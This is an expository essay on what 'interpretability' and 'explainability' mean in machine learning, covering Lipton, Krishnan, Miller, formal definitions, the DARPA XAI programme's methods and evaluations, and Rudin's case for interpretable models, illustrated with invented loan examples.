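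Researchers interested in causes hope that a model's associations will suggest hypotheses for experiments. Transferability concerns whether a model will keep working when conditions change, including when people react to it. Lipton's example is FICO, an American credit-scoring company that cited interpretability as a reason for choosing a simple statistical model. Borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, even though this doesn't make them better able to repay. A model is informative if it gives decision-makers something beyond its answer, such as similar past cases. People concerned with fairness want to check decisions against ethical standards and to contest the bad ones.

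These motives call for different things. Seeing the records of a few similar past borrowers might help a loan officer think through an unusual application, but would be of little use to an auditor looking for racial discrimination. A formula that borrowers can read is easier to contest, and probably also easier to game.

Lipton then separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which offers other useful information about it. He distinguished three kinds of transparency:

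- Simulatability means that a person can take an input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability means that each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure, for instance because they can prove that it will reach a single solution even on new data.

Simulatability may itself mean either that a person can work through a model for one input or that a person can grasp the whole model. A decision tree that asks 15 yes-or-no questions on every path has 32,768 possible endings. A loan officer could take one applicant through it in a few minutes but could not grasp the whole tree.

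Decomposability can mislead, because the meaning of a number may depend on what else is in the model. Lipton mentions the link between vaccination and the risk of flu, which can change direction when a model includes age. The following invented figures show how:

| People who caught flu | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger people | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
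| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

Vaccination halves the risk in both age groups, but older people are more vulnerable and more often vaccinated. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, would therefore make vaccination look harmful if vaccination were its only input. Adding age as an input would reverse the sign of vaccination's weight. Both weights are easy to read, but a reader who saw only one of the models would not know that the sign depends on whether age is included.

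Post-hoc explanations include text, pictures, accounts of single decisions and examples of similar cases. Lipton pointed out that people are interpretable only in this sense. We can't observe how a colleague's brain reaches a decision, but the colleague can give reasons. Those reasons may be false, and Lipton cited evidence that hiring and admissions decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He feared that researchers who optimised explanations to satisfy people would, deliberately or not, produce explanations that were similarly plausible but false.

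### A linear model and a small network

Researchers often said that linear models were interpretable and deep networks were not. Lipton replied that the answer depends on the sense of the word. Two of his senses can give different answers for the same pair of models. Suppose a bank has a linear model with 3,000 inputs, most of which its engineers built by hand to raise accuracy. A typical input is the ratio of two moving averages of the account balance. The bank also has a neural network with 11 adjustable numbers, which takes income, debts and missed payments, passes them through two intermediate units and produces a score.

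| | Linear model with 3,000 inputs | Network with three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | No, since each score takes 3,000 multiplications | Yes, since each score takes eight |
| Decomposability | Poor, because few inputs mean anything to a loan officer | Mixed, because the inputs are familiar but the intermediate units are not |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes, under standard conditions | No, since training may end at different solutions |

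The network is easier to calculate by hand, while the linear model's training procedure is better understood. Which one is more interpretable depends on which of these properties is chosen as the criterion. Real deep networks are far too large to calculate by hand, so the example does not make them transparent in that sense. But Lipton had found a similar trade-off in his own work on hospital records, where linear models approached the accuracy of neural networks only with elaborate inputs that were hard to interpret.

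He asked researchers to define interpretability whenever they made a claim about it. They could demonstrate a form of transparency directly, but for a post-hoc explanation they should state an objective and show that the explanation meets it. He also warned against giving up accuracy for transparency too readily, because a transparent model that earns doctors' trust today might hold back later improvements in health care.

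### Pursuing the aims directly

The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further in *Against Interpretability* (2020) and questioned whether there is an important black-box problem at all. Krishnan argued that "interpretability" and related words lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms. Replacing the word with "understandable" does not help much. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also called *Against Interpretability*, lists three things people might need to understand: the prediction, the workings that produced it, and the justification for it.

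An explanation of what caused a decision may not show whether the decision was justified. If we ask someone why they gave an answer, we do not want to hear how their neurons fired. Similarly, a full trace of the network's multiplications would show what caused a refusal, but not whether refusing was reasonable. MYCIN's tetracycline rule also came without the medical reason behind it. Krishnan concluded that without an adequate account of interpretability, nobody can judge whether a measurable property of a model captures it.

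Krishnan also argues that people often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that they can pursue those aims in other ways. Anyone who makes interpretability the goal wrongly treats "one possible solution as the problem itself". For example, a regulator can monitor a lender's decisions for disparities without a readable model.

Krishnan's argument is persuasive when people can state the aim precisely enough to test for it, but less so in Doshi-Velez and Kim's cases of incompleteness, where they can't. Sometimes an explanation is also part of the aim. For example, a lender legally required to give refused applicants its principal reasons cannot do so with a table of approval rates, even if the rates are fair. Krishnan did not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concepts, and recommended restating discussions in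 terms of the ends where possible.

Other philosophers responded to the same lack of clarity by trying to resolve it. Páez argued in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that attempts at explanation lack a well-defined goal unless researchers know what it means for someone to understand a model or a decision. Páez therefore wanted the field to begin with an account of understanding.

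### Explanation as an answer to somebody's question

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which first appeared in 2017, the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. He described interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and pointed out features of everyday explanation that AI researchers had mostly ignored.

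Explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, though they may not state the alternative. An applicant who asks why a bank refused her a loan may mean "rather than approving it", and the answer could be that she missed two payments. If she means "rather than offering a smaller loan", the answer might be that the bank doesn't make small loans. If she is comparing herself with a neighbour who was successful, the relevant fact may be that the neighbour has been employed for longer. DARPA's questions about why a system did one thing and not another are contrastive in the same way.

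Explanations are also selective. A full causal history of the refusal would include every input, the 50,000 past loans and the bank's decision to buy the software. People normally mention one or two causes, and choose them partly by what seems unusual. Finally, explanations are social, in that the explainer adapts them to what the listener already believes. Miller illustrated this with an imagined conversation about a program that classifies pictures of small animals. The user asks why it labelled one a spider rather than a beetle, and the program mentions the eight legs but leaves out everything that spiders and beetles share. When the user objects that an octopus has eight legs too, the program has to explain that it classifies only arthropods.

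If Miller is right, a model's interpretability depends on who is asking. An accurate statement about missed payments answers only one of the applicant's three questions. His account also complicates the demand for complete explanations, because a good everyday explanation deliberately omits most of the causes. But his evidence concerns how people explain things and which explanations they accept. An explanation could be contrastive, brief and suited to its listener, and still misdescribe the network. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) applies a more demanding standard, asking whether researchers' explanations let affected people and regulators understand, discuss and potentially contest a decision.

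### Working without a single definition

One reply to Lipton and Krishnan is that researchers can study a concept with several meanings if they take one task at a time. Colin and colleagues found that certain saliency maps helped people predict a husky classifier's output. To do this, they needed a task, a score and a comparison group, but not a settled definition of interpretability. Lipton's own advice and Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation also support this approach.

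Results on interpretability are hard to combine when the studies measure different things. A reviewer who counted a study of people's preferences and a study of their predictions as two successes for "interpretability" would be treating two different measures as one. A formal definition could prevent this mistake, and some researchers think they have one.

### Inference equivariance

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, object that existing definitions give designers no guidance on how to build an interpretable model. Their definition compares the model's inference with a person's. They illustrate it with a function that takes two binary features of a picture and returns 0 or 1. Someone then translates the first feature as "this is a one", the second as "this is red", and an output of 1 as "this number is even".

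Take a picture of a zero that is not red. Its features are (0, 0), and there are two ways to reach a conclusion about it:

1. Run the function on (0, 0), which gives 1, and translate the result as "even".
2. Translate (0, 0) as "not a one, not red", and let a person work out that the number, which must be zero, is even.

Both routes lead to the same answer. If they do so for every possible input, the function has inference equivariance and counts as interpretable to that person. In symbols, let *m* be the model, *h* the person's reasoning and *τ* the translation. The requirement is that

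*τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*)) for every input *x*.

In other words, it makes no difference whether we translate before or after drawing the conclusion. This resembles forward simulation, except that the person must be right about every possible input. If the two orders give the same result for only some inputs, the function is partially interpretable. The translation also has to be sound. If it describes both 0 and 1 as "this is a one", the person can't tell the numbers apart and will get some answers wrong.

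Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that checking the definition directly is intractable. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels. A computer checking a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years, and each comparison would also require a person's response.

Barbiero and colleagues propose replacing the raw input with a short list of concepts. Suppose that once we know the values of five yes-or-no concepts, the pixels of an image provide no further information about the output. There are then only 32 combinations to check. They write this condition as *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) = 0, where *I* is the information that the pixels *X* provide about the output *Y* once the concepts *C* are known. The words for the concepts must also refer to the same objects for the person as for the model. For example, "red" may be translated as the Latin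 *rubrum*, but not as *unum*, which means "one".

Much of the difficulty then lies in the concepts. Somebody has to show that the five concepts capture everything relevant, and that the model's "missed payment" covers the same cases as the loan officer's. Designers typically try to get this match by training a model on a reference such as human labels, but agreement on labelled examples does not guarantee agreement on new ones. The definition also takes as given the person's reasoning, *h*, which only experiments with people can reveal.

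The 2025 definition makes any function interpretable in principle, since a suitable *h* and *τ* always exist. Predicting a model's outputs correctly also does not show that a person understands how it works. A network might reproduce the bank's rule list exactly through thousands of weights that mostly cancel out. The loan officer could predict every output, but would have no idea what to expect if an engineer changed one weight. The same researchers and two new co-authors later concluded, in *Position: Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), that the ability to predict outputs is necessary but not sufficient. They also require the model to keep only the information needed for the task, use concepts with the same meanings as the user's, and take a form that the user can reason about. For a user who can think only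 in linear terms, the model must be linear. They hypothesize that these conditions are sufficient.

Barbiero and colleagues report that a well-known textbook, Murphy's *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2023), takes the opposite position, that there is no universal mathematical definition of interpretability and never will be. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Inference equivariance is a universal formula, but it cannot be applied until somebody specifies a user and a translation, and a model that passes for one user may fail for another.

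### How specialists use the two words

People who work with explanations every day might still share an informal understanding that theorists have overlooked. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists in natural language processing, most of them from industry. They asked each to define "explainability" and "interpretability" and to say whether the words differ in meaning.

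Seven of the 15 participants used "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Ten connected explainability with a model's outputs, "regardless of the model's inner workings", as one put it, and ten connected interpretability with the model itself, including its internals. At least two of the seven who used the words interchangeably were therefore among those who linked interpretability with the model itself. One participant mentioned how a model's weights are updated, which belongs under Lipton's algorithmic transparency.

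Dhaini and colleagues recruited a small sample through contacts, online searches and a referral, so it can't show how common each usage is, but it does show that experienced people in one branch of the field disagree. The academics' terminology varied more than the practitioners', although there were too few academics to draw much from this. The distinction most interviewees drew also differs from Doshi-Velez and Kim's usage, in which an understandable account of an output is a form of interpretability.

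### A proposal to abandon explanations for users

In February 2026, nearly 50 researchers argued in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the confusion is too deep to fix (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026). They criticized post-hoc explanations meant to build users' trust, but not models that people can follow directly. They argued that explanations detailed enough to be faithful are too complicated for users, while those simple enough to understand leave out or distort what the model does.

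They also argued that explainable AI either never finishes or becomes unnecessary. Suppose a simple model explains the bank's network. If the simple model is incomplete or unfaithful, users need another model to explain how it relates to the network, and that model may need explaining in turn, without end. If the simple model is complete and faithful, the network is no longer a black box and needs no explanation.

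Neither half of this argument is convincing. A loan officer can check a partial explanation without another model, by removing the missed payments from an application and running it through the network again. A complete explanation is still useful, because the network was a black box until somebody produced the explanation. Part of the paradox comes from how Afroogh and colleagues define explainable AI. Their definition covers only explanations that are unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, and they classify systems with explanations known to be faithful as interpretable AI.

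Their distinction between explaining a model and explaining the world is more useful. They give the example of a loan model that uses age to correct other variables. In a simple version, the bank records a score that mixes financial strain with an effect of age:

score = strain + age effect.

In this example, the score reflects both strain and age, but only strain predicts default. A good model will subtract the age effect from the score to recover the strain, so it needs to know each applicant's age even though age has no relation to default. An explanation that lists age among the most important variables therefore describes the model correctly, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that age affects repayment. Researchers can avoid this particular confusion by saying whether they are explaining the model or the borrowers' behavior.

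Afroogh and colleagues want experts to verify and certify the outputs of AI systems, so that users can rely on them as patients rely on paracetamol, even though scientists still do not fully understand how it works. They also want firmer scientific foundations, systems adapted to particular groups of users, and technical analysis of models that makes no claims about the world. They accept that existing methods help developers find bugs. Like Krishnan, they would pursue reliability directly, and their approach has the same difficulty with failures that nobody thought to test for.

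### A proposal to put definitions first

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) would rather reform the field. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, published in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, they argued that researchers had developed methods before deciding what the methods should achieve, and that findings therefore did not build on one another. They want researchers to state what each paper explains, to whom and for what purpose, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test their explanations with users in the intended setting.

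Researchers have not agreed on what an explanation is, or on what particular kinds of explanation should contain. Many methods also have settings with no clear meaning. LIME, for example, changes an input many times and fits a simple formula to the resulting outputs, but the user must decide how far the changes should go. Suppose an applicant owes $18,000, and the network's output hardly varies with debt except for a sharp improvement once debt falls to $15,000. LIME's formula will show that debt hardly matters if the changes are at most $1,000, but that it matters a great deal if they go up to $10,000. Both results can be accurate for the range they cover, and "the importance of debt" isn't defined precisely enough to choose between them.

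Moshkovitz and colleagues use counterfactual explanations as their example of a well-specified aim. These give the smallest change to an input that would produce a different output, such as reducing an applicant's debt to $15,000. Anyone with access to the network can check such an explanation. The designer still has to decide how to compare different changes, since a $3,000 cut in debt is not obviously smaller than an extra year in the same job. Moshkovitz and colleagues also note that a counterfactual can be faithful but useless, for instance if it tells people to change their age. They contrast counterfactuals with research on extracting "human-understandable concepts" from networks, which often leaves "concept" undefined.

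Some researchers may think existing methods are too flawed to provide a basis for theory, and would rather discard them and try new ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations can consist of clear goals and evaluations for future methods, and need not be theorems about current ones. Other researchers may expect quicker benefits from developing methods without a theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that shared principles will reduce wasted effort in the long run, but this prediction is difficult to test in advance.

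The last objection is that deep learning succeeded before anyone had a theory of it, so explainability might do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues respond that deep learning had a clear sign of progress, because models made fewer errors on shared tests, whereas explainability has none. This is their best reply, though it may be too sweeping. The scores that Colin and colleagues gave to saliency maps provide such a sign for one narrow purpose, and researchers could use them to improve methods without a general theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not ask anyone to stop developing methods, and they exempt research on the internals of models that aims purely to understand deep learning.

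### Plural meanings and untestable claims

The demand for refutable claims helps to separate harmless disagreement from the harmful kind. Lipton thought that explanations under European law would have to rest on falsifiable propositions if people were to contest them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build the same requirement into their definition of that field. The bank might make any of the following claims about its models:

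| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| A loan officer can work out the rule list's answer within two minutes | Officers who take longer or get it wrong |
| Training on these records always produces the same model | Two training runs that end differently |
| Cutting this applicant's debt to $15,000 is the smallest cut that would lead to approval | Approval after a smaller cut, or refusal after this one |
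| Debt was the most important factor | Nothing, until the bank says which changes to the application it is comparing |
| The network has learned the concept of financial distress | Nothing, until the bank says which applicants the concept covers |
| The explanation makes the network interpretable | Nothing, until the bank names a user and says what that user should be able to do |

The claims about the officer's speed, the training runs and the debt reduction concern different things, but researchers could harmlessly call them all claims about interpretability. Each has its own test, and none depends on a universal definition. The other claims are too vague to be wrong. The bank can fix them by adding the missing details, but it would then have to accept the results of the tests.

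Someone can also test a network for interpretability in one sense and then claim it in another. Suppose the bank shows that loan officers can predict the network's outputs, therefore calls the network interpretable, and then assures a regulator that its staff know how the network reaches decisions. The experiment supports only the claim about prediction. If debt and postcode were closely correlated, as in the earlier example, an officer could predict nearly every refusal from debt without discovering that the network used the postcode.

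## The DARPA explainable AI programme and what it found

From May 2017 to 2021, DARPA paid 11 teams to build AI systems that could explain themselves and to test the explanations on people. The programme's records can be used to compare what the agency expected in 2016 with what it had five years later. They can't be used to determine what difference the programme made, because there was no second group of projects working without DARPA's plan and money.

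### What DARPA asked for

Gunning and Aha define explainable AI for the DARPA programme as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future. The last requirement, which is absent from Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability, makes DARPA's definition easier to test, because researchers can ask users what the system will do next and then check their answers.

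Gunning worded the six questions as a user might put them to the system. The answers in this table are invented for the bank's loan model:

| The user's question | An answer a loan officer could use |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | The applicant missed two payments this year |
| Why not something else? | A smaller loan would still be too large for her income |
| When do you succeed? | With salaried applicants who have long credit records |
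| When do you fail? | With people who have recently moved to the country |
| When can I trust you? | When the records are complete and the score is far from the cut-off |
| How do I correct an error? | Add the missing foreign credit record and run the model again |

DARPA expected the least progress on the last question. Gunning's call for proposals describes the ability to correct mistakes as beyond most machine learning techniques of the time, and the evaluation plan lists it as "extra credit".

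The teams worked in two problem areas. In data analytics, a system searches large collections of video, images and text and makes recommendations to an intelligence analyst, who has to discard the false alarms. In autonomy, an operator reviews what a simulated vehicle or other agent did and decides which missions to give it next. Data analytics relies mainly on classification, and autonomy on reinforcement learning.

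In his slides for bidders, Gunning expected eight to twelve teams, each costing between $800,000 and $2 million a year and including specialists in both machine learning and human-computer interaction. Of the 11 teams DARPA selected, five worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. In the first phase, which lasted 18 months, developers used their own test problems. In the second phase, of 30 months, they were all to work on common problems set by the evaluator.

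### Three strategies and some of the systems

DARPA sorted the technical work into three strategies. Deep explanation changes a neural network or its training so that the network learns features that are easier to explain, or adds a second network that generates explanations. Interpretable models have a structure that people can follow more directly. Model induction, as in LIME, treats any model as a black box, experiments with its inputs and outputs, and infers a simpler model that approximates it.

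Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, used deep explanation in a system that answers questions about pictures. Its researchers matched individual neurons in a network with concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those neurons respond strongly to a picture, the system can report that the object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. It can also highlight the relevant parts of the picture, retrieve similar cases from its training data, and give reasons for rejecting other answers. All of these explanations depend on the match between neurons and concepts. If the "wheel" neuron also responds to dinner plates, the bicycle explanation will be plausible but not quite faithful to how the network reached its answer.

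A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas built interpretable probabilistic models, from a family that includes decision trees, and used them to recognise activities in videos of people cooking. Users could inspect the model, correct it and add background knowledge, so this was one of the few systems aimed directly at the sixth question.

Charles River Analytics used model induction to explain systems including a network that detects pedestrians. Its software first looks for how the network represents concepts the user has chosen. It then adds or removes each concept, records the effect on the output, builds a causal model from the results, and turns that model into a short narrative. Because the software intervenes on the network, it can separate factors that usually occur together, such as debt and postcode in the earlier loan example. The causal model is still an approximation, and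 Gunning acknowledged in AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself* that an induced model may not be the exact algorithm inside the black box.

Rutgers University explained models with examples, using a method called Bayesian teaching. The method assumes that a learner starts with several hypotheses about the model and updates them by Bayes' rule. It then looks for the few examples that would lead such a learner to the right hypothesis. The score of a set of examples *D* is

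*P*(*h* | *D*) = *P*(*D* | *h*) *P*(*h*) / Σ *P*(*D* | *h*′) *P*(*h*′),

where *h* is the correct hypothesis and the sum covers all the hypotheses the learner considers.

Suppose a loan officer thinks the bank's network refuses people either for missed payments or for high debt, considers the two equally likely, and allows for exceptions in 10 per cent of cases. The true reason is missed payments. A refused applicant with missed payments and high debt fits both hypotheses, so the officer's belief in the true reason stays at 0.5. A refused applicant with missed payments and low debt fits only the true reason, and raises the belief to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. A second such applicant raises it to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Bayesian teaching would therefore show the officer the two applicants with low debt, even if refused applicants with missed payments and high debt are far more common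 in the bank's records.

Real loan officers may not reason like this, so the method needs testing with people. Gunning and Aha report that in experiments with unfamiliar images, the chosen examples made people's reasoning about a model more accurate. With familiar images, they report, the examples helped users judge accurately how far to trust the model's predictions. They also report that explanations from a team at SRI International, a research institute, substantially improved users' performance in initial studies. They give no numbers for either team's results.

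### From explanation to appropriate trust

To compare such results, the programme needed an account of what an explanation is supposed to do. The psychology team provided one, which the evaluator adopted as a template for experiments:

| Stage | What should happen | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system gives a recommendation and its reasons | Independent experts check the explanation against a list of criteria |
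| Satisfaction | The user feels that she understands | She rates the explanation's completeness, usefulness and accuracy |
| Mental model | Her picture of the system becomes more accurate | She predicts what the system will do, or describes how it works |
| Task performance | She makes better decisions with the system | Researchers count correct decisions and record the time taken |
| Appropriate trust | She relies on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong | Researchers compare her reliance with the system's actual errors |

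For example, a loan officer reads that the network refused an applicant because of missed payments. The explanation seems clear to her, and after 20 cases she notices that the network treats disputed payments as missed ones. She starts checking for disputes and overrules several bad refusals, but continues to accept the network's other decisions. Whether she trusted or mistrusted the network at first, she now has a better sense of when to rely on it.

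One stage does not always lead to the next, however. The officer might be satisfied by an explanation that misdescribes the network, or understand the network well but have no time to check for disputes. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) present the links as hypotheses in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, the psychology team's guide to measurement. They warn in particular against assuming that good performance shows a good mental model, because an officer could make better decisions simply by copying an accurate network's answers.

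Gunning and Aha list four conditions for the experiments. Users work with the explainable system and its full explanations, with the same system and partial explanations, with the same system and no explanations, or with a state-of-the-art system that offers none. The following invented results, for loan officers judging 100 applications, show why the last two are both necessary:

| Condition | Correct decisions |
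|---|---|
| State-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself | 84 |
| Explainable system, no explanations | 80 |
| Explainable system, partial explanations | 83 |
| Explainable system, full explanations | 86 |

Explanations add six correct decisions, but the bank would gain only two by replacing its present system. This is because, without explanations, the officers do worse with the explainable system than with the present one. A team that didn't test the state-of-the-art system would have overstated the practical benefit.

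None of the four conditions uses an empty explanation, which would serve as a placebo. Without one, researchers can't tell whether people benefit from an explanation's content or from slowing down to read it.

### The questionnaires and their critics

Hoffman and colleagues distinguished the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it. Experts who did not build the system can judge goodness from the text alone, using a checklist. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system after working with it, and the team measured it with a questionnaire.

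The team began with nine statements about an explanation, such as that it has sufficient detail or is useful to the user's goals. At a DARPA meeting, 35 people, mostly researchers in the field, judged whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. The team dropped the statement about irrelevant details, which many had found confusing, and kept the other eight.

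The team summarised the judgements with the content validity ratio. If *n* of *N* raters support an item, the ratio is

(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2),

so it is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when half do. C. H. Lawshe, who devised the ratio in 1975, counted only the raters who called an item essential. Hoffman and colleagues also counted those who called it useful, which is a lower bar. Even so, the average was 0.43 among raters with doctorates, below the threshold of 0.50 that the team cited. It was 0.60 among computer scientists.

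Next, eight students and junior researchers at the team's own institute rated good and bad explanations of subjects such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. This was an easy test, since the bad explanations were sparse and included irrelevant details and false statements, yet the difference was only marginally significant (*p* < .08). The reported test statistic of .455 doesn't fit that *p*-value, but 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The team concluded that the scale was valid. A safer conclusion is that its items are consistent with one another and that it can probably detect a very poor explanation.

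Later experiments suggest it may not detect an empty explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) gives the example of a chess tutor that has just recommended a move. The tutor might add "This move is the most advantageous", which the player already knows, or it might point out that the move forks the king and rook, which the player could use in another game.

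In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same researchers asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for fictional people to claim their state pensions. One group practised without explanations, another with empty ones and the third with useful ones. All three then took a test without help. The group with useful explanations made smaller errors than the group with empty ones, and earned larger bonuses for accuracy than either of the others. But people rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying on the researchers' own short questionnaire, which resembles Hoffman's. Because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, the result is weak evidence about any explanation method, but it is good evidence against using satisfaction as a substitute for a test of understanding.

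In *Position: We can measure XAI explanations better with templates* (2020), Jonathan Dodge and Margaret Burnett of the Oregon State team argued that satisfaction ratings can assess one or a few explanations, but that users can't rate all of the thousands a system may generate. They called for better ways of judging the goodness of explanations.

The psychology team also recommended a trust questionnaire, assembled mostly from existing ones. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) note that the questionnaire had been recommended without evidence of validity, so they tested it. They showed 1,485 people videos of chatbots and self-driving vehicles that behaved well or badly. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.55 for the good chatbot and 1.73 for the bad one, and 3.14 for the good vehicle and 1.65 for the bad one. The questionnaire's items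 were also highly consistent with one another.

The trust questionnaire works better than expected, given its origins. Its main weakness, according to Scharowski and colleagues, is that it measures only trust, from low to high. Someone with no opinion of a chatbot and someone with good reason to distrust it may both give low scores. The researchers found signs that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, although they say their study design can't establish this.

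Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust is appropriate. Suppose 20 of the network's 100 recommendations are wrong, and two loan officers each accept 80. One rejects the 20 wrong ones, while the other rejects 20 good ones. They might report the same level of trust. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a later paper by members of the psychology team, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) say that an explanation should raise trust only when the trust is justified. A study that reports higher trust as a success without checking whether it was justified has not met the programme's own goal.

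### What DARPA planned and what it got

When the programme ended, its managers and evaluator reviewed it in Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. Their account differs from the plan of 2016 in several ways:

| Plan in 2016 | Outcome in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Developers test their systems on common problems in the second phase | Teams kept working on a variety of problems |
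| The evaluator measures how well each system's explanations work | The evaluator scored the design of each team's user studies |
| The psychology team delivers a computational model that predicts whether explanations will work | The team produced descriptive models only |
| Developers contribute software to a shared toolkit | The programme published a toolkit of code, papers and reports |

The common problems were meant to prevent each team from tailoring a problem to its own method. Gunning's update of November 2017 still listed candidates, including answering questions about films, the strategy game StarCraft II and a driving simulator. According to the 2021 review, it soon became clear that exploring many approaches in many domains would be more valuable. That may be true, but the change made the teams' results harder to compare. If one team explains answers about pictures and another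 explains the behaviour of a simulated aircraft, a difference between their results may come from the task. The programme therefore can't show which of its three strategies works best.

Instead of common problems, the evaluator introduced a scoring system for user studies, which covered the task, participants, hypothesis, explanations and analysis, among other elements. A high score means that a study could give a trustworthy answer, even if that answer is that explanations don't help.

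The computational model, due after 24 months, was meant to predict from psychological theory how well the developers' explanations would perform. DARPA planned to check the predictions every year. Such a model could have replaced some user studies, but Gunning and colleagues concede that it was "a bridge too far". Without one, they consider user studies "the gold standard".

The programme ran many user studies, with about 12,700 participants in total. Some 1,900 worked under a researcher's supervision, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, mostly through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The programme's call for proposals had envisaged a similar mixture, with automated tests at any time, studies with online participants perhaps monthly and intensive studies once a year. These roughly parallel Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation. One of the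 larger user studies, by the Oregon State team, tested explanations of a game-playing agent.

Gunning and colleagues conclude that no single kind of explanation suits every user, and that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction. They also highlight a finding from the University of California, Berkeley, that users trusted a system more if it could take advice from them, beyond the effect of explanations. Users have good reason to want this, since giving advice lets them act on what an explanation reveals. But Gunning and colleagues do not say whether the system had become more trustworthy or whether users had become better at spotting its mistakes.

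The four people who wrote the review all had a stake in the programme. David Gunning created it, Matt Turek managed it from 2019, Eric Vorm led the evaluation and Yunyan Wang provided technical support to DARPA as a contractor. The journal accepted the review three weeks after receiving it, which left little time for anyone to check the studies behind it. The four are the best available witnesses to what DARPA planned, what it dropped and how many people took part. Their admissions of failure are also credible, since they had no reason to invent them.

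Their judgement that the programme succeeded needs other support, because they don't say how many of the studies found a benefit, how large the benefits were or how many studies found none. They also can't show that the programme stimulated research that would not have happened anyway, because interest in explanation was already growing quickly when the programme began. Readers who want to know whether a particular explanation helped have to read the individual studies.

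### Does an explainable model have to be less accurate?

The programme assumed an inherent tension between a model's performance and its explainability, which later accounts stated less firmly. In the 2016 call, Gunning wrote that there "is" such a tension. In 2019, Gunning and Aha wrote that there "seems to be" one. The 2021 review said the programme had "assumed" this tension, but added that the assumption had fitted the research of the time.

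Gunning had marked the graph in his 2016 slides as notional, but it looks like experimental results. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reprinted it in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* and called it fictional. Neither axis has units, and Rudin asked which algorithms anyone would use to draw it. Comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would mainly show that methods had improved in 34 years.

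There is a sound mathematical idea behind the assumption. Let *F* be all the models a bank could use, *S* the ones its staff can follow, and *L*(*f*) the error of model *f* on future applicants. Since *S* is part of *F*,

min *L*(*f*) over *S* ≥ min *L*(*f*) over *F*.

Limiting the choice of models can never improve the best one available, but it may not make it worse, and the inequality gives no reason to expect a large gap. Rudin argued that many data sets allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a set this large will often include one that people can follow. The bank also has to find a good model from limited data, and a more flexible method may fit chance patterns in the records and produce a worse model than a simple method would.

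Rudin's main evidence came from structured data, meaning tables of meaningful variables such as age or income. One example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It may draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin and her colleagues found a rule list that was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Florida. It predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can check these rules against his own record, and would notice if a clerk had typed the wrong number of offences.

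She also argued that readable models can lead to better accuracy. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she worked with messy records, some more than a century old. People who can see what a model is doing may notice that a variable is wrong, repair the data and train a better model. A test that runs several algorithms once on the same fixed data set does not measure this benefit.

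Rudin objected more broadly to using post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions. Suppose a simple model agrees with the bank's network for 90 per cent of applicants. For the other 10 per cent, it gives reasons for a decision that the network did not make, and applicants can't tell which group they are in. If the simple model always agreed with the network, the bank could use it instead. Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she suggested requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

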